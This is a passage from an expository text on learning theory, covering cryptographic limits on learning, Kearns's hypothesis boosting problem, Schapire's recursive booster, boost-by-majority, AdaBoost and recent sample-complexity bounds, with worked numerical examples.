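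The attacker decrypts a new ciphertext by applying all n hypotheses and writing their outputs in order. The chance that at least one output is wrong is at most the sum of the individual errors, which is at most n · α/n = α. Choosing slightly smaller ε and δ brings the total failure probability below α, which contradicts the requirement on attackers.

The theorem rules out only strong learning. For 1,000-bit messages and α = 0.1, each hypothesis must be right 99.99% of the time, so hypotheses that are each right 51% of the time would be useless for decrypting. The difficulty of inverting a function also does not generally imply that single bits are hard to predict. A trapdoor function could reveal half of each message and still be hard to invert because the other half stays hidden. The proofs for RSA and Blum integers avoid this problem by using the theorem of Alexi and colleagues. For other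 schemes, boosting extends the result to weak learning.

If we assume only that trapdoor schemes exist, all we know about decryption is that it takes polynomial time, so the theorem shows only that polynomial-size circuits are hard to learn. Goldreich and colleagues had already proved this from a weaker assumption, that one-way functions exist. The theorem is useful when someone finds a particular cryptosystem with very simple decryption, because it then shows that another class of simple rules is hard to learn.

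### Small hypotheses that fit the data

Kearns and Valiant also used the Occam's razor theorem, by which finding consistent hypotheses much shorter than the sample is enough for PAC learning. Since a learner for formulas would break RSA, an efficient method for finding such hypotheses would break it too.

Let S be a sample labelled by some Boolean formula, let |S| be its length in bits, and let opt be the length of the shortest consistent hypothesis of whatever kind is allowed. Kearns and Valiant showed that, for any constants α ≥ 1 and β < 1, finding a consistent hypothesis of length at most

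opt^α · |S|^β

is as hard as each of the three cryptographic problems. Here α is just an exponent, unrelated to the failure probability above. The bound is very generous. With β = 1 the task would be trivial, because a table that copies the sample has length of about |S|. The theorem is about what happens as the sizes grow, but some figures indicate the scale. With α = 1 and β = 1/2, a rule of 1,000 bits and a sample of 100 million bits, a hypothesis of 10 million bits would be acceptable. That is 10,000 times longer than necessary, and only ten times shorter than the sample.

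The same holds for acyclic automata and for constant-depth threshold circuits. It holds even if the hypothesis has to agree with only slightly more than half of the sample, since finding such a hypothesis would still give a weak learner. For general circuits, a result of this type follows from the existence of one-way functions.

For automata, Kearns and Valiant translated the problem into a generalised form of graph colouring, which they called formula colouring. The goal is to colour a set of variables with as few colours as possible while satisfying a list of conditions. Some conditions require two variables to have different colours, as in ordinary graph colouring. Others require that if one pair of variables shares a colour, another pair does too.

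To turn a sample of labelled strings into a colouring problem, we create a variable for each prefix of each string. The variable's colour represents the automaton's state after reading that prefix. If two prefixes lead to the same state and the same symbol follows both, the next states must also be the same, so the variables for the two extended prefixes must share a colour. A string labelled 1 and a string labelled 0 must end in different states, so their variables must have different colours. A colouring that meets these conditions with k colours corresponds to an automaton with k states that is consistent with the sample.

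The length of the list of conditions is roughly the square of the sample's length. Approximating the smallest number of colours is therefore as hard as the cryptographic problems for any β below 1/2, with the length of the list in place of |S|. This was much stronger than any result then proved for ordinary graph colouring, where it was known to be NP-hard only to get within a factor of less than two of the smallest number of colours. The new result does not carry over to ordinary graphs, because it depends on the second kind of condition.

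For threshold circuits, the task amounts to finding weights that make a neural network reproduce a given set of inputs and outputs, which researchers called the loading problem. In 1988, Judd, and separately Blum and Rivest, showed that this is hard if P ≠ NP. Training might still have been easy when the network is substantially larger than the smallest one that fits, or when it has to fit only part of the data. Kearns and Valiant's theorem covers both cases, but it needs the stronger cryptographic assumptions. If any of the three problems is hard, no efficient training method can fit every sample that a small network of constant depth could have labelled, even if the trained network may have any layout and be far larger than the original.

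## The question of boosting and what cryptography ruled out

Kearns and Valiant proved that even a weak learner for Boolean formulas would break RSA, but they did not know whether every weakly learnable class is also strongly learnable. Kearns (1988) called this the hypothesis boosting problem in *Thoughts on Hypothesis Boosting*, a project he wrote for a machine learning class that December.

A positive answer might come with a practical method for turning poor hypotheses into very accurate ones. A negative answer would mean that efficient algorithms can learn some classes only up to a certain accuracy. At the time, nobody could even show that a small advantage could always be increased slightly.

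Kearns used the version of the PAC model with two distributions, D⁺ over positive instances and D⁻ over negative ones. A weak learner's hypothesis must be right with probability at least 1/2 + γ under each distribution. The strong learner may use a different kind of hypothesis from the weak learner, although Kearns was also interested in the case where both must use the same kind.

Kearns first examined whether a learner can always do as well as random guessing. A fixed rule cannot guess at random, so a learner restricted to simple rules may be unable to match random guessing. For example, if the target is a two-term DNF formula and the hypothesis must be a single conjunction, it is not clear that an efficient learner can do as well as guessing. Kearns showed that pseudorandom functions remove this difficulty if one-way functions exist. The learner ignores its data, picks a random key, and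 returns the first output bit of the corresponding function as its hypothesis. For any target that is easy to evaluate, this hypothesis does as well as guessing, up to a negligible difference. If it did noticeably worse on some distribution, checking an unknown function against the target on points from that distribution would distinguish pseudorandom functions from truly random ones.

### Enough examples, but perhaps not enough time

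Weak learning needs about as many examples as strong learning, up to polynomial factors. To see why, take a class of VC dimension d, and let the distribution be uniform over d instances that its rules can label in every possible way. After m examples the learner knows at most m of the labels. If the target was chosen at random, the remaining labels are coin flips, so the learner's average accuracy is at most

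m/d + (1/2)(1 − m/d) = 1/2 + m/(2d).

With a VC dimension of d = 1,000 and m = 100 examples, the guaranteed advantage over random guessing is at most 5 percentage points. An advantage of γ requires about 2γd examples. So if a weak learner uses polynomially many examples and its advantage is at least one over a polynomial, d must be polynomial too. A learner with unlimited computing time can then reach any accuracy from polynomially many examples by searching for a hypothesis consistent with them.

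Kearns proved that, given polynomially many examples and exponential time, any class that is weakly learnable is also strongly learnable. He derived this from a lower bound on sample size that he had proved with Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Valiant. Therefore, if a class is weakly but not strongly learnable, the data must be sufficient but the computation too hard, as in problems from cryptography.

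### Two giveaway points

Kearns built his example from the quadratic residue problem, in which the learner must tell residues from non-residues modulo a product N of two secret primes. He added two points, z₁ and z₂, to the domain. Every concept in the class labels z₁ positive and z₂ negative, so a learner can classify both without any data.

He then restricted the distributions. D⁺ gives z₁ a weight of 1% and spreads the other 99% evenly over the residues. D⁻ does the same with z₂ and the non-residues. A learner that answers correctly on the special points and flips a coin everywhere else has accuracy

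0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505

on each distribution. This is a constant advantage of half a percentage point, so the class is weakly learnable under these distributions.

Suppose an efficient learner reached 51% accuracy overall. If a is its accuracy on the residues and non-residues, then 0.01 + 0.99a must be at least 0.51, so a must be at least 0.50/0.99, or about 50.5%. Kearns gave the required advantage over guessing as 1 percent, about twice the true figure, but the argument works with either number. The Quadratic Residue Assumption rules out even an advantage of one over a polynomial, which is far less than half a percentage point for large N. If the assumption holds, no efficient learner can get noticeably above 50.5% overall.

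Kearns's 1988 argument fails because it leaves out the restriction to numbers with Jacobi symbol +1. Without that restriction, a learner that rejected every number with symbol −1 and accepted all others would be right on every residue and on two thirds of the non-residues, well above 51%. Kearns included the restriction in his 1990 book, and the example works with it.

The ceiling is 50.5% because the special points have a weight of 1%. With weight w, the ceiling is w + (1 − w)/2, or (1 + w)/2. If w were 90%, an efficient learner could reach 95% accuracy but no higher.

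This example leaves the boosting question open, because the class is weakly learnable only under the restricted distributions. If D⁺ and D⁻ give no weight to z₁ and z₂, only the residue problem remains, and no efficient learner can do noticeably better than guessing. The example does show that a weak learner for the target distribution alone is not enough, so a proof that boosting is possible must also use the guarantee that the class is weakly learnable under other distributions.

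Kearns, crediting J. Killian, warned that the residue example does not prove that a booster must run the weak learner on altered distributions. Weak learnability under every distribution is a strong property of a class, and it might imply that some efficient algorithm finds a fully consistent hypothesis directly. A strong learner would then not have to call the weak learner at all. The example also does not rule out any particular booster that keeps the distribution fixed, since such a booster might still work for all classes that are weakly learnable under every distribution.

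### A majority vote over repeated runs

The simplest booster of that kind runs the weak learner many times on the original distribution and classifies new instances by majority vote. This would work if the hypotheses made independent errors. On any instance that each hypothesis gets right with probability 51%, a vote among 10,000 of them would be right about 98% of the time. But runs of the same algorithm on the same distribution can keep making the same mistakes, as Kearns showed with a five-variable example.

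The weak learner is a version of Valiant's crossing-out method that stops early. It starts with the conjunction of all five variables, without negations. After each deletion it tests its hypothesis on fresh positive examples, and it stops as soon as the hypothesis gets noticeably more than half of them right. The hypothesis never accepts a negative instance, so the learner doesn't need to test it on those. The target is x₁, and D⁺ has four instances.

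| Instance | Weight | Variable it crosses out |
|---|---|---|
| 10111 | 0.51 | x₂ |
| 11011 | 0.24 | x₃ |
| 11101 | 0.24 | x₄ |
| 11110 | 0.01 | x₅ |

With probability 0.51, the first example is 10111. The hypothesis then becomes "x₁ AND x₃ AND x₄ AND x₅", which accepts only 10111 among the four instances and is therefore right on 51% of D⁺, so the learner stops. If another instance comes first, the learner must continue until 10111 arrives, because the other three instances together weigh only 0.49.

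A run therefore crosses out x₅ only if 11110 arrives before 10111, which has probability 0.01/0.52, or about 1.9%. In the other 98.1% of runs (Kearns put it at 99%), x₅ stays in the hypothesis and 11110 is rejected. The majority vote then rejects 11110 too, so its error on D⁺ is at least 1% however many runs are combined, which shows that voting does not give arbitrarily high accuracy.

The vote does much worse than that. A run crosses out x₃ only if 11011 arrives before 10111, which has probability 0.24/0.75, or 32%. The same is true of x₄ and 11101. Most runs therefore also reject 11011 and 11101, and the vote is right only on 10111, which is 51% of D⁺. A single run is right on about 66% of D⁺ on average, so voting makes the result worse. Conjunctions are easy to learn by other means, so the failure comes from the voting method rather than the class.

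### Skew learning and filtering

Kearns came closest to a booster when he proved that every class with an efficient "skew learner" is strongly learnable. A skew learner's hypothesis makes no errors on one of the two distributions but may be wrong on almost all of the other. If it is perfect on D⁺, for example, it needs to reject only a fraction 1/p of D⁻, where p is a polynomial.

The proof uses filtering, which passes only some of the oracle's examples to the learner. The first run produces a hypothesis h₁ that accepts every positive instance and some fraction of the negative ones. The second run gets all the positive examples, but only the negative examples that h₁ wrongly accepts. The resulting hypothesis h₂ must reject at least a fraction 1/p of these. In each later run, the only negative examples are those that all earlier hypotheses accept.

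The final hypothesis is the AND of all the others, so it accepts an instance only if every one of them does. It makes no errors on D⁺, because none of its parts does. Its error on D⁻ shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − 1/p with each run, so after l runs it is at most

(1 − 1/p)ˡ ≤ e^(−l/p).

Bringing this below ε takes about p·ln(1/ε) runs. With p = 100, an error of 1% takes about 460 runs. Kearns wrote that about p runs should be enough, but 100 runs could leave an error of 37%. Filtering takes a manageable number of draws, because while the error on D⁻ is above ε, a negative example gets through the filter at least once in every 1/ε draws on average. Once the error is below ε, the procedure can stop.

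The theorem also holds if the skew learner makes a few errors on D⁺. These errors can add up over several runs, so each run must stay below its share of the total error allowed for the final hypothesis. The method gives up a little accuracy on D⁺ to gain a lot on the other distribution.

Kearns applied the theorem to DNF formulas with two terms. The skew learner looks for an OR of two literals that accepts every positive example and as few negative ones as possible. A negative instance makes at least one literal in each term false. The OR of those two literals rejects the instance but accepts every positive instance, since a positive instance makes all the literals in one of the terms true. There are at most n² ways to choose one literal from each term, so at least one choice rejects a fraction 1/n² of D⁻. The final hypothesis is an AND of such clauses, which is a 2-CNF formula, the same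 kind that the improper learner described earlier would use. Kearns's method needs more time and examples than that learner, but it can stop early when moderate accuracy is enough, and it may then give a shorter hypothesis.

Skew learning made Kearns think that boosting might be possible in general. One kind of weak learner finds a small region where it knows the right label and flips a coin elsewhere. Answering "positive" instead of flipping the coin turns it into a skew learner, which filtering can then boost.

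The learner in the residue example works this way, and it shows where the restriction on distributions matters. Its first skew hypothesis rejects z₂ and accepts everything else. The filter then removes z₂ from the negative examples, leaving the second run with non-residues that are all hard to recognize. The restricted guarantee does not cover that distribution, so the process stops after one step.

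A weak learner might instead find a slight correlation spread over a large part of the distribution. It then makes errors on both sides, and the skew theorem does not apply. For this case Kearns proposed three procedures that he hoped either to prove correct or to rule out. All three train each new run on the failures of earlier hypotheses and take a majority vote at the end. The first gives the new run an example only if all earlier hypotheses were wrong about it, the second if a majority were, and the third if one earlier hypothesis picked at random was.

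All three procedures fail on a small example. Suppose the target is x₁, and x₂ agrees with it on 51% of the positive instances and 51% of the negative ones. Suppose also that the weak learner returns x₂ or NOT x₂ whenever either has enough of an advantage, and looks for a better variable only when neither does. The first run returns x₂. NOT x₂ is right wherever x₂ is wrong, so the second run returns NOT x₂. The two hypotheses are never both wrong on the same instance, so the first two procedures have nothing left to train on. The third can continue, but it produces only more copies of x₂ and NOT x₂, and no vote among these is more accurate than x₂ alone.

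### Monotone functions under the uniform distribution

Another gap between weak and strong learning needs no cryptographic assumption. A Boolean function is monotone if changing an input bit from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0, as with the rule "at least three of these five symptoms are present." Kearns and Valiant showed in 1989 that the class of all monotone functions is weakly but not strongly learnable when the instances are uniformly distributed.

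Strong learning fails because the class of monotone functions is too rich. Any function that is 0 on every string with fewer than n/2 ones and 1 on every string with more is monotone, whatever labels it gives to the strings with exactly n/2 ones. For n = 100, there are about 10²⁹ strings with exactly n/2 ones, about 8% of all instances. A learner that has seen only a tiny part of them has to guess on the rest, so its error is about 4%. In general the error is about 0.4/√n, and a strong learner would have to get well below that in polynomial time.

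Monotone functions can be weakly learned because their output must be related to the number of ones in the input. The first algorithm, by Kearns, Li and Valiant, returned either a constant or the single variable that agreed best with the data, and its advantage was on the order of 1/n. In 1998, Blum, Burch and Langford improved this to the order of 1/√n in *On Learning Monotone Boolean Functions*. Their even simpler learner chooses among three hypotheses: always 0, always 1, and the majority function, which outputs 1 if at least half of the bits are 1.

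To see why this works, let n be odd and let pₖ be the fraction of strings with k ones that the target labels 1. Because the target is monotone, pₖ never falls as k rises. Pairing the strings that have k ones with those that have n − k ones shows that the accuracy of the majority function is

1/2 + Σ (pₙ₋ₖ − pₖ) · Pr[k ones], summed over all k below n/2.

No term in the sum is negative, but the terms could in principle be tiny. For targets that label exactly half of all strings 1, Blum and colleagues used the Kruskal–Katona theorem from combinatorics to show that pₖ must rise at some minimum rate. Except in a case where the majority function does much better anyway, the difference pₙ₋ₖ − pₖ is at least 0.4/√n across the quarter of strings with the fewest ones. The advantage is then at least a quarter of that, or 0.1/√n. If the target labels far more or far fewer than half of the strings 1,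 one of the constant functions does well. Allowing for the cases in between, the guaranteed advantage is 0.04/√n, or 50.4% accuracy for 100 variables.

Blum and colleagues also proved that little improvement is possible. No learner that sees polynomially many examples can guarantee an advantage that grows faster than (log n)/√n, even with membership queries. The best known accuracy, 1/2 + c·(log n)/√n for some constant c > 0, reaches this limit up to a constant factor and comes from *KKL, Kruskal–Katona, and Monotone Nets* (O'Donnell and Wimmer, 2013). High accuracy takes much longer. Servedio cites an algorithm by Bshouty and Tamon that achieves error ε in time n^O(√n/ε), and a nearly matching lower bound.

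The limit of Blum and colleagues is information-theoretic. Their hard targets are random DNF formulas with roughly n^(log n) terms, too large to evaluate in polynomial time, so the limit might not apply to monotone functions that are easy to compute. Dachman-Soled, Lee and colleagues showed in *Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Monotone Functions* (2009) that almost the same limit does apply if one-way functions exist. They first labelled the middle layer with a pseudorandom function, which keeps the circuit small but makes the target only mildly hard to learn, because most strings lie outside that layer. They then used hardness amplification, which Ryan O'Donnell had developed for monotone functions, to make the target nearly as hard to learn as possible.

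The resulting targets have polynomial-size monotone circuits, which use only AND and OR gates. For any fixed ε > 0, no efficient learner can reach an accuracy of 1/2 + 1/n^(1/2 − ε) on them under the uniform distribution, even with membership queries. The three-hypothesis method achieves an advantage over random guessing on the order of 1/√n, just below this limit. Assuming that factoring Blum integers is hard, Dachman-Soled and colleagues proved the same limit for monotone circuits of logarithmic depth.

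In his 1990 book, Kearns concluded from the monotone functions that no efficient method can convert weak learners into strong ones while keeping the distribution fixed. As with the residues, weak learnability disappears when the distribution changes. If all the weight is on the middle layer, the labels there can be arbitrary and no efficient learner can beat guessing. In *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, Schapire (1990) proved that weak and strong learning are equivalent in the distribution-free model, although, according to the paper, a difference had seemed plausible given two such separations and the failure of majority voting.

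## How boosting turns a weak learner into a strong one

Schapire proved the equivalence with a booster that filters examples and takes a majority vote, as Kearns had tried, but filters differently. Kearns had trained each new run on the mistakes of earlier hypotheses, where a weak learner can return the negation of the first hypothesis, h₁. Schapire's second run gets equal parts of instances that h₁ classifies correctly and incorrectly. On that mixture, h₁ and its negation are each right exactly half the time, so the weak learner has to return a different hypothesis.

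Suppose a patient has a disease exactly when at least three of five particular symptoms are present, and the data record 100 symptoms without indicating which five matter. A weak learner can return the single symptom that agrees best with the diagnoses in its sample. For every patient, at least three of the five relevant symptoms agree with the diagnosis. The five therefore have an average accuracy of at least 60% under any distribution of patients, and the best of them does at least as well. Sampling error aside, the weak learner has an advantage γ of 0.1 on every distribution.

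### Three hypotheses and a vote

Let α be the largest error the weak learner can have on any distribution, so α = 0.4 in the example. Schapire's booster first runs the weak learner on the original distribution D to get the hypothesis h₁.

The booster then builds a second distribution, D₂. To draw an instance from D₂, it flips a fair coin. On heads it calls the example oracle until it gets an instance that h₁ classifies correctly, and on tails until it gets one that h₁ misclassifies. It then runs the weak learner on D₂ to produce h₂.

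The third distribution, D₃, covers only the instances on which h₁ and h₂ disagree. To draw each example, the booster again calls the oracle until it gets such an instance. The weak learner produces h₃ from these examples. The final hypothesis is the majority vote of the three. Where h₁ and h₂ agree, it gives their label, and elsewhere it gives the label of h₃.

To bound the error of the vote, divide the instances into four groups, with these probabilities under D.

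| | h₂ right | h₂ wrong |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ right | x | w |
| h₁ wrong | y | z |

The vote is always wrong on the group with probability z. On the two groups where h₁ and h₂ disagree, it is wrong whenever h₃ is. The weak learner's guarantee on D₃, a distribution that the booster made, limits this to a fraction α of those groups, so

error ≤ z + α(w + y).

Let a₁ be the error of h₁ under D, and a₂ the error of h₂ under D₂. The mistakes of h₁ have total weight a₁ under D and 1/2 under D₂, and the remaining instances go from 1 − a₁ to 1/2. Therefore

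a₂ = z/(2a₁) + w/(2(1 − a₁)).

Solving this for w and replacing y by a₁ − z turns the bound into

error ≤ α[a₁ + 2a₂(1 − a₁)] − z(α/a₁ − 1).

Since a₁ is at most α, the last term only lowers the bound, and we can drop it. The proof now uses the guarantee on D₂, the other distribution that the booster made, to replace a₂ by α. The expression in square brackets becomes 2α + a₁(1 − 2α), which is largest when a₁ = α. The error is therefore at most

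g(α) = 3α² − 2α³.

With α = 0.4, this is 0.352. If all three hypotheses have error 0.4 and h₂ makes mistakes equally often in both halves of D₂, then z = 0.16 and w = y = 0.24, so the error is 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.352. If h₂ instead corrects every mistake of h₁, then z = 0, w = 0.48 and y = 0.4, and the error is again 0.4 × 0.88 = 0.352. A majority vote among three hypotheses with independent errors of 40% would also be wrong 35.2% of the time. Altering the distributions provides the benefit of independent errors, which repeated runs on a single distribution do not provide.

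### Repeating the step

To reduce the error further, the booster treats the whole procedure as a slightly better learner and applies the same three steps to it.

| Levels | Error at most | Weak-learner calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.352 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.284 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.197 | 27 |
| 4 | 0.101 | 81 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 243 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 729 |

Only one of the 729 calls to the weak learner at six levels of recursion uses the original distribution D. The other 728 use distributions that the booster made, often by filtering examples that had already been filtered. If the weak learner's guarantee held only for D, the hypotheses from those 728 calls would have no guarantee.

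Progress is slow at first and then very fast. While the error is above 1/4, each level multiplies the advantage by at least 11/8. Once the error x is below 1/4, the next level brings it to at most 3x², so each level roughly squares the error. Schapire concluded that the number of levels grows only as log(1/γ) + log log(1/ε). The number of calls is at most 3 to that power, which is polynomial in 1/γ and log(1/ε) but can still be large. With γ = 0.01, bringing the error below 0.1% takes twelve levels and up to 531,441 calls.

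Each level must also limit the chance of failure. It learns three hypotheses and makes two estimates of their errors. Each of these five steps fails with probability at most δ/5, so the total chance of failure is at most δ.

The theorem also settled a question about the definition of weak learning. Haussler and others proved that the one-distribution and two-distribution models are equivalent, but one direction of their proof requires errors that can be made arbitrarily small, so it does not convert a one-distribution weak learner into a two-distribution one. With boosting, one can first make the learner strong and then convert it.

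### Waiting for rare examples

If h₁ is very accurate, the booster may need many draws to find the mistakes that D₂ requires. For example, if h₁ is wrong once in a million draws, finding one mistake takes about a million draws.

Schapire's booster avoids this by measuring errors before it filters. Suppose the current level must reach error ε. The booster estimates the error of h₁ to within ε/3. If the estimate is at most 2ε/3, h₁ already has error at most ε, and the booster returns it without building D₂. Otherwise the true error is at least ε/3, and finding a mistake takes at most 3/ε draws on average.

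D₃ could cause the same problem if h₁ and h₂ rarely disagreed. The booster therefore estimates the error of h₂ on D and returns h₂ if that error is low enough. Schapire showed that otherwise h₁ and h₂ disagree with probability at least ε/4, so finding a disagreement takes at most 4/ε draws on average. This step again uses the guarantee that h₂ does better than guessing on D₂. Without it, h₂ could equal h₁, and the booster would never find a disagreement.

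These waits multiply, because a filter at one level draws from the filtered examples of the level above. In the six-level case, the bound for a single example at the deepest level is about 30 billion draws. Schapire reduced this bound by having the booster add random mistakes to h₁ while it builds D₂ and D₃, so that its error is never below half of the allowed α. The wait at each level then depends on 1/α instead of 1/ε, and the six-level bound falls to about 180 million draws. The final vote uses the original h₁, whose smaller error can only help.

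### One large vote

*Boosting a Weak Learning Algorithm by Majority* (Freund, 1990) replaced the nested votes with a single majority vote over all the hypotheses. Freund's algorithm, boost-by-majority, combines the smallest possible number of hypotheses.

In *Boosting*, Hsu (2020) derives the algorithm as a game of T rounds on a fixed sample of m labelled examples. In each round, the booster assigns weights to the examples, and the weak learner returns a hypothesis that correctly labels examples carrying at least a fraction 1/2 + γ of the total weight. Each hypothesis has one vote. An example's lead is the number of correct votes minus incorrect votes it has received so far, and the booster wins if every lead is positive at the end.

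Boost-by-majority treats each future vote on an example as an independent coin flip that is correct with probability 1/2 + γ. It weights each example in proportion to the chance, under this assumption, that the next vote will decide whether the final majority is correct. An example gets little weight if its correct votes are far ahead, or so far behind that they are unlikely to catch up. If T is odd, all the weight in the last round goes to the examples whose votes are tied.

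To see why this works, let φₜ(s) be the probability, under the coin-flip model, that an example with lead s after round t ends with a lead of zero or less. Summed over all examples, φ is the number of mistakes that the model predicts. Let q be half the chance that the next vote is decisive, and let z be 1 if that vote is right and −1 if it is wrong. Hsu's recurrence gives

φₜ(s + z) = φₜ₋₁(s) − q(z − 2γ).

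The weights are proportional to q, and the new hypothesis is right on at least a fraction 1/2 + γ of the total weight. The sum of q(z − 2γ) over the examples is therefore at least zero, so the predicted number of mistakes never rises. This step uses the weak learner's guarantee in every round, on weights the booster chose.

At the start, the predicted number of mistakes is m times the chance that T coin flips fail to give a majority of right votes. At the end, it is the actual number of mistakes, counting ties. If the starting value is below 1, the vote must classify every example correctly. With 1,000 examples and γ = 0.1, 235 rounds are enough, while the simpler bound m·exp(−2γ²T) requires 346.

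Boost-by-majority requires a value for γ in advance because its weights depend on γ. In practice γ is usually unknown, and the algorithm does not benefit when some hypotheses are more accurate than the minimum γ guarantees.

### AdaBoost

In *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, Freund and Schapire (1995) removed this requirement with AdaBoost (adaptive boosting). They derived it from a method for a gambler who divides his bets among friends and shifts money toward those who have done well. AdaBoost replaces the friends with examples and shifts weight toward those that the hypotheses get wrong.

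AdaBoost starts from a sample of m examples, with labels yᵢ written as 1 and −1, and gives each example weight 1/m. In round t it does three things:

1. It runs the weak learner on the current weights Dₜ, gets a hypothesis hₜ, and computes its weighted error εₜ.
2. It gives hₜ the vote weight vₜ = ½ ln((1 − εₜ)/εₜ).
3. It multiplies the weight of each example by exp(−vₜ) if hₜ is right on it and by exp(vₜ) if hₜ is wrong. It then divides all the weights by their sum, Zₜ, so that they add up to 1.

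After T rounds, the final hypothesis returns the sign of F(x) = v₁h₁(x) + … + v_T h_T(x).

If the weak learner takes examples instead of weights, the booster can give it random draws from the weighted sample. The booster computes εₜ exactly, so it can detect when a call to the weak learner has failed and repeat it.

Suppose there are ten equally weighted examples and the first hypothesis, h₁, is wrong on four of them, so its error is 0.4. Its vote weight is ½ ln 1.5, or 0.20. After the update, each of the four has weight 0.125 and each of the other six has weight 0.083. Each group now has a total weight of one half, so h₁ is right exactly half the time on the new distribution, as under Schapire's D₂. AdaBoost reweights the examples in this way after every round. A hypothesis with error 0.1 would get a vote weight of 1.10, more than five times as much as h₁, and one with error 0.5 would get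 a vote weight of zero.

The proof that training error falls starts by following one example through all T updates. Its final weight is

D_{T+1}(i) = exp(−yᵢF(xᵢ)) / (m·Z₁Z₂⋯Z_T).

The final weights add up to 1, so the average of exp(−yᵢF(xᵢ)) over the sample equals the product Z₁Z₂⋯Z_T. If the vote misclassifies an example, yᵢF(xᵢ) is zero or negative, and the exponential is at least 1. The fraction of misclassified examples is therefore at most this product.

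Each Zₜ is easy to calculate. The examples that hₜ gets right have total weight 1 − εₜ and the rest have εₜ, so

Zₜ = (1 − εₜ)exp(−vₜ) + εₜexp(vₜ) = 2√(εₜ(1 − εₜ)).

Freund and Schapire's choice of vₜ makes this sum as small as possible. Writing εₜ as 1/2 − γₜ gives Zₜ = √(1 − 4γₜ²), which is at most exp(−2γₜ²). The training error is therefore at most

exp(−2(γ₁² + γ₂² + … + γ_T²)) ≤ exp(−2γ²T).

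The last inequality relies on every γₜ being at least γ, so the weak learner's guarantee is applied in each of the T rounds, to weightings that AdaBoost made from the mistakes of earlier rounds.

With γ = 0.1, each round reduces the bound by about 2%, so after 346 rounds it is below 1/1,000. A single mistake on 1,000 examples would be an error of 1/1,000, so there can be no mistakes. If half the hypotheses had an advantage of 0.2 instead, 140 rounds would be enough, and AdaBoost would benefit from the larger advantages without being given them in advance. Freund and Schapire expected this adaptivity to matter in practice, because weak learners tend to do worse as the distributions move away from the original one.

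A vote can fit the sample only if the guarantee on altered weightings holds. The margin of a vote on an example is the share of the voting weight on the right label minus the share on the wrong one. If no available hypothesis beats chance on some weighting, then the weighted average margin of any vote is at most zero, so the vote cannot be right on every example. Hsu uses von Neumann's minimax theorem to prove that every weighting of the sample has a hypothesis with advantage at least γ if and only if some weighted vote has a margin of at least 2γ on every example. In the medical example, an equal vote among the five relevant symptoms has a margin of at least 3/5 − 2/5 = 0.2. The weak learner does not know which five symptoms are relevant, but AdaBoost still finds a vote that fits the data.

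### From training error to true error

A vote that fits its sample could still be inaccurate on new instances. The counting argument for consistent hypotheses is one way to rule this out. If the weak learner chooses among |H| hypotheses, there are at most |H|ᵀ unweighted votes of T hypotheses, and the logarithm of this bound is T·ln|H|. The number of rounds, T, grows only with the logarithm of the sample size, so a large enough sample outgrows T·ln|H|.

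Counting the presence and absence of each of the 100 symptoms, |H| is 200. With γ = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this argument shows that boost-by-majority needs about 27,100 examples and 511 rounds. Searching all 75 million sets of five symptoms for a consistent rule would need only 212 examples. As with the improper learner for three-term formulas, the faster method has a weaker guarantee for the same amount of data.

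For a weak learner whose hypotheses have VC dimension d, the same reasoning bounds the true error by a constant times

d·ln(m/d)·ln m/(γ²m) + ln(1/δ)/m.

Practitioners often found that AdaBoost's accuracy on new data kept improving long after training error reached zero. Judging by counting alone, one should stop at that point, because every further round enlarges the set of possible votes. The usual explanation for the improvement is that the margins keep growing. According to *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost* (Høgsgaard, 2026), all margins exceed γ/2 after ln(m)/γ² rounds. With 1,000 training examples and γ = 0.1, this takes 691 rounds, after which at least 52.5% of the voting weight is on the right label for every example.

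When margins are large, the number of hypotheses in the vote has almost no effect on overfitting. Suppose we form a small vote by drawing hypotheses at random from a large one, each with probability proportional to its vote weight. If the margins are about γ, on the order of ln(m)/γ² draws are enough for the small vote to agree with the large one on nearly all instances with such margins. A vote of a million hypotheses is therefore no more likely to overfit than a vote of a few thousand. Hsu uses this argument to prove an error bound that does not depend on the number of rounds.

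### How many examples a booster needs

Larsen and Ritzert (2022), in *Optimal Weak to Strong Learning*, found the number of examples that boosting requires in the worst case. Up to a constant factor, it is

d/(εγ²) + ln(1/δ)/ε.

Their algorithm takes many overlapping subsamples of the data, runs a variant of AdaBoost on each, and takes a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. Each classifier needs only 99.5% accuracy, which large margins guarantee without extra logarithmic factors. The final majority vote then reduces the error to the optimal level. The matching lower bound shows that some classes, though not necessarily all, require this many examples, even if the algorithm has unlimited computing time and knows both the concept class and the distribution.

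Høgsgaard, Larsen and Ritzert (2023), in *AdaBoost is not an Optimal Weak to Strong Learner*, constructed a weak learner for which AdaBoost needs about ln(1/ε) times as many examples as the optimum. AdaBoost always gives every training example some weight, so this weak learner can tell from the weights which points are missing from the sample. Its hypotheses have the required advantage on the weighted sample, which is all the weak-learning guarantee covers, but they are wrong slightly more than half the time on a chosen set of missing points. These errors accumulate over the rounds, so the final vote misclassifies many of those points.

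In July 2026, Høgsgaard proved that the loss is never worse than one such factor. The error of AdaBoost is at most a constant times

d·ln(mγ²/d)/(mγ²) + ln(1/δ)/m,

which matches the known lower bound. With d = 10, γ = 0.1 and a million examples, the logarithm is about 7, so AdaBoost's worst-case error is roughly seven times the optimum, ignoring constants. The proof idea came from exchanges with the language model ChatGPT 5.5. It extends an earlier result for a finite set of base hypotheses, *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* (2025), to all sets of finite VC dimension when every training example has a large margin. Removing the extra factor may take little additional machinery. *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers* (2025) showed that a majority vote of just three large-margin classifiers has the optimal expected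 error.

All these bounds describe the weak learner's hypotheses by their VC dimension alone. This can be misleading, because the booster outputs a vote among many of those hypotheses rather than a single one. In *Boosting and the Expressive Power of Simple Weak Learners*, Da Cunha, Larsen and Zou (2026) showed that the γ-VC dimension determines the number of examples needed much more precisely. Noga Alon and others had introduced it to measure what boosted votes can express.

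The γ-VC dimension of a set H of hypotheses is the size of the largest set of points for which, however the points are labelled and weighted, some hypothesis in H has advantage γ. (Da Cunha and colleagues write γ for twice the advantage.) At the maximum advantage of 1/2, this is the ordinary VC dimension. A smaller γ is easier to achieve, so the dimension never shrinks as γ falls.

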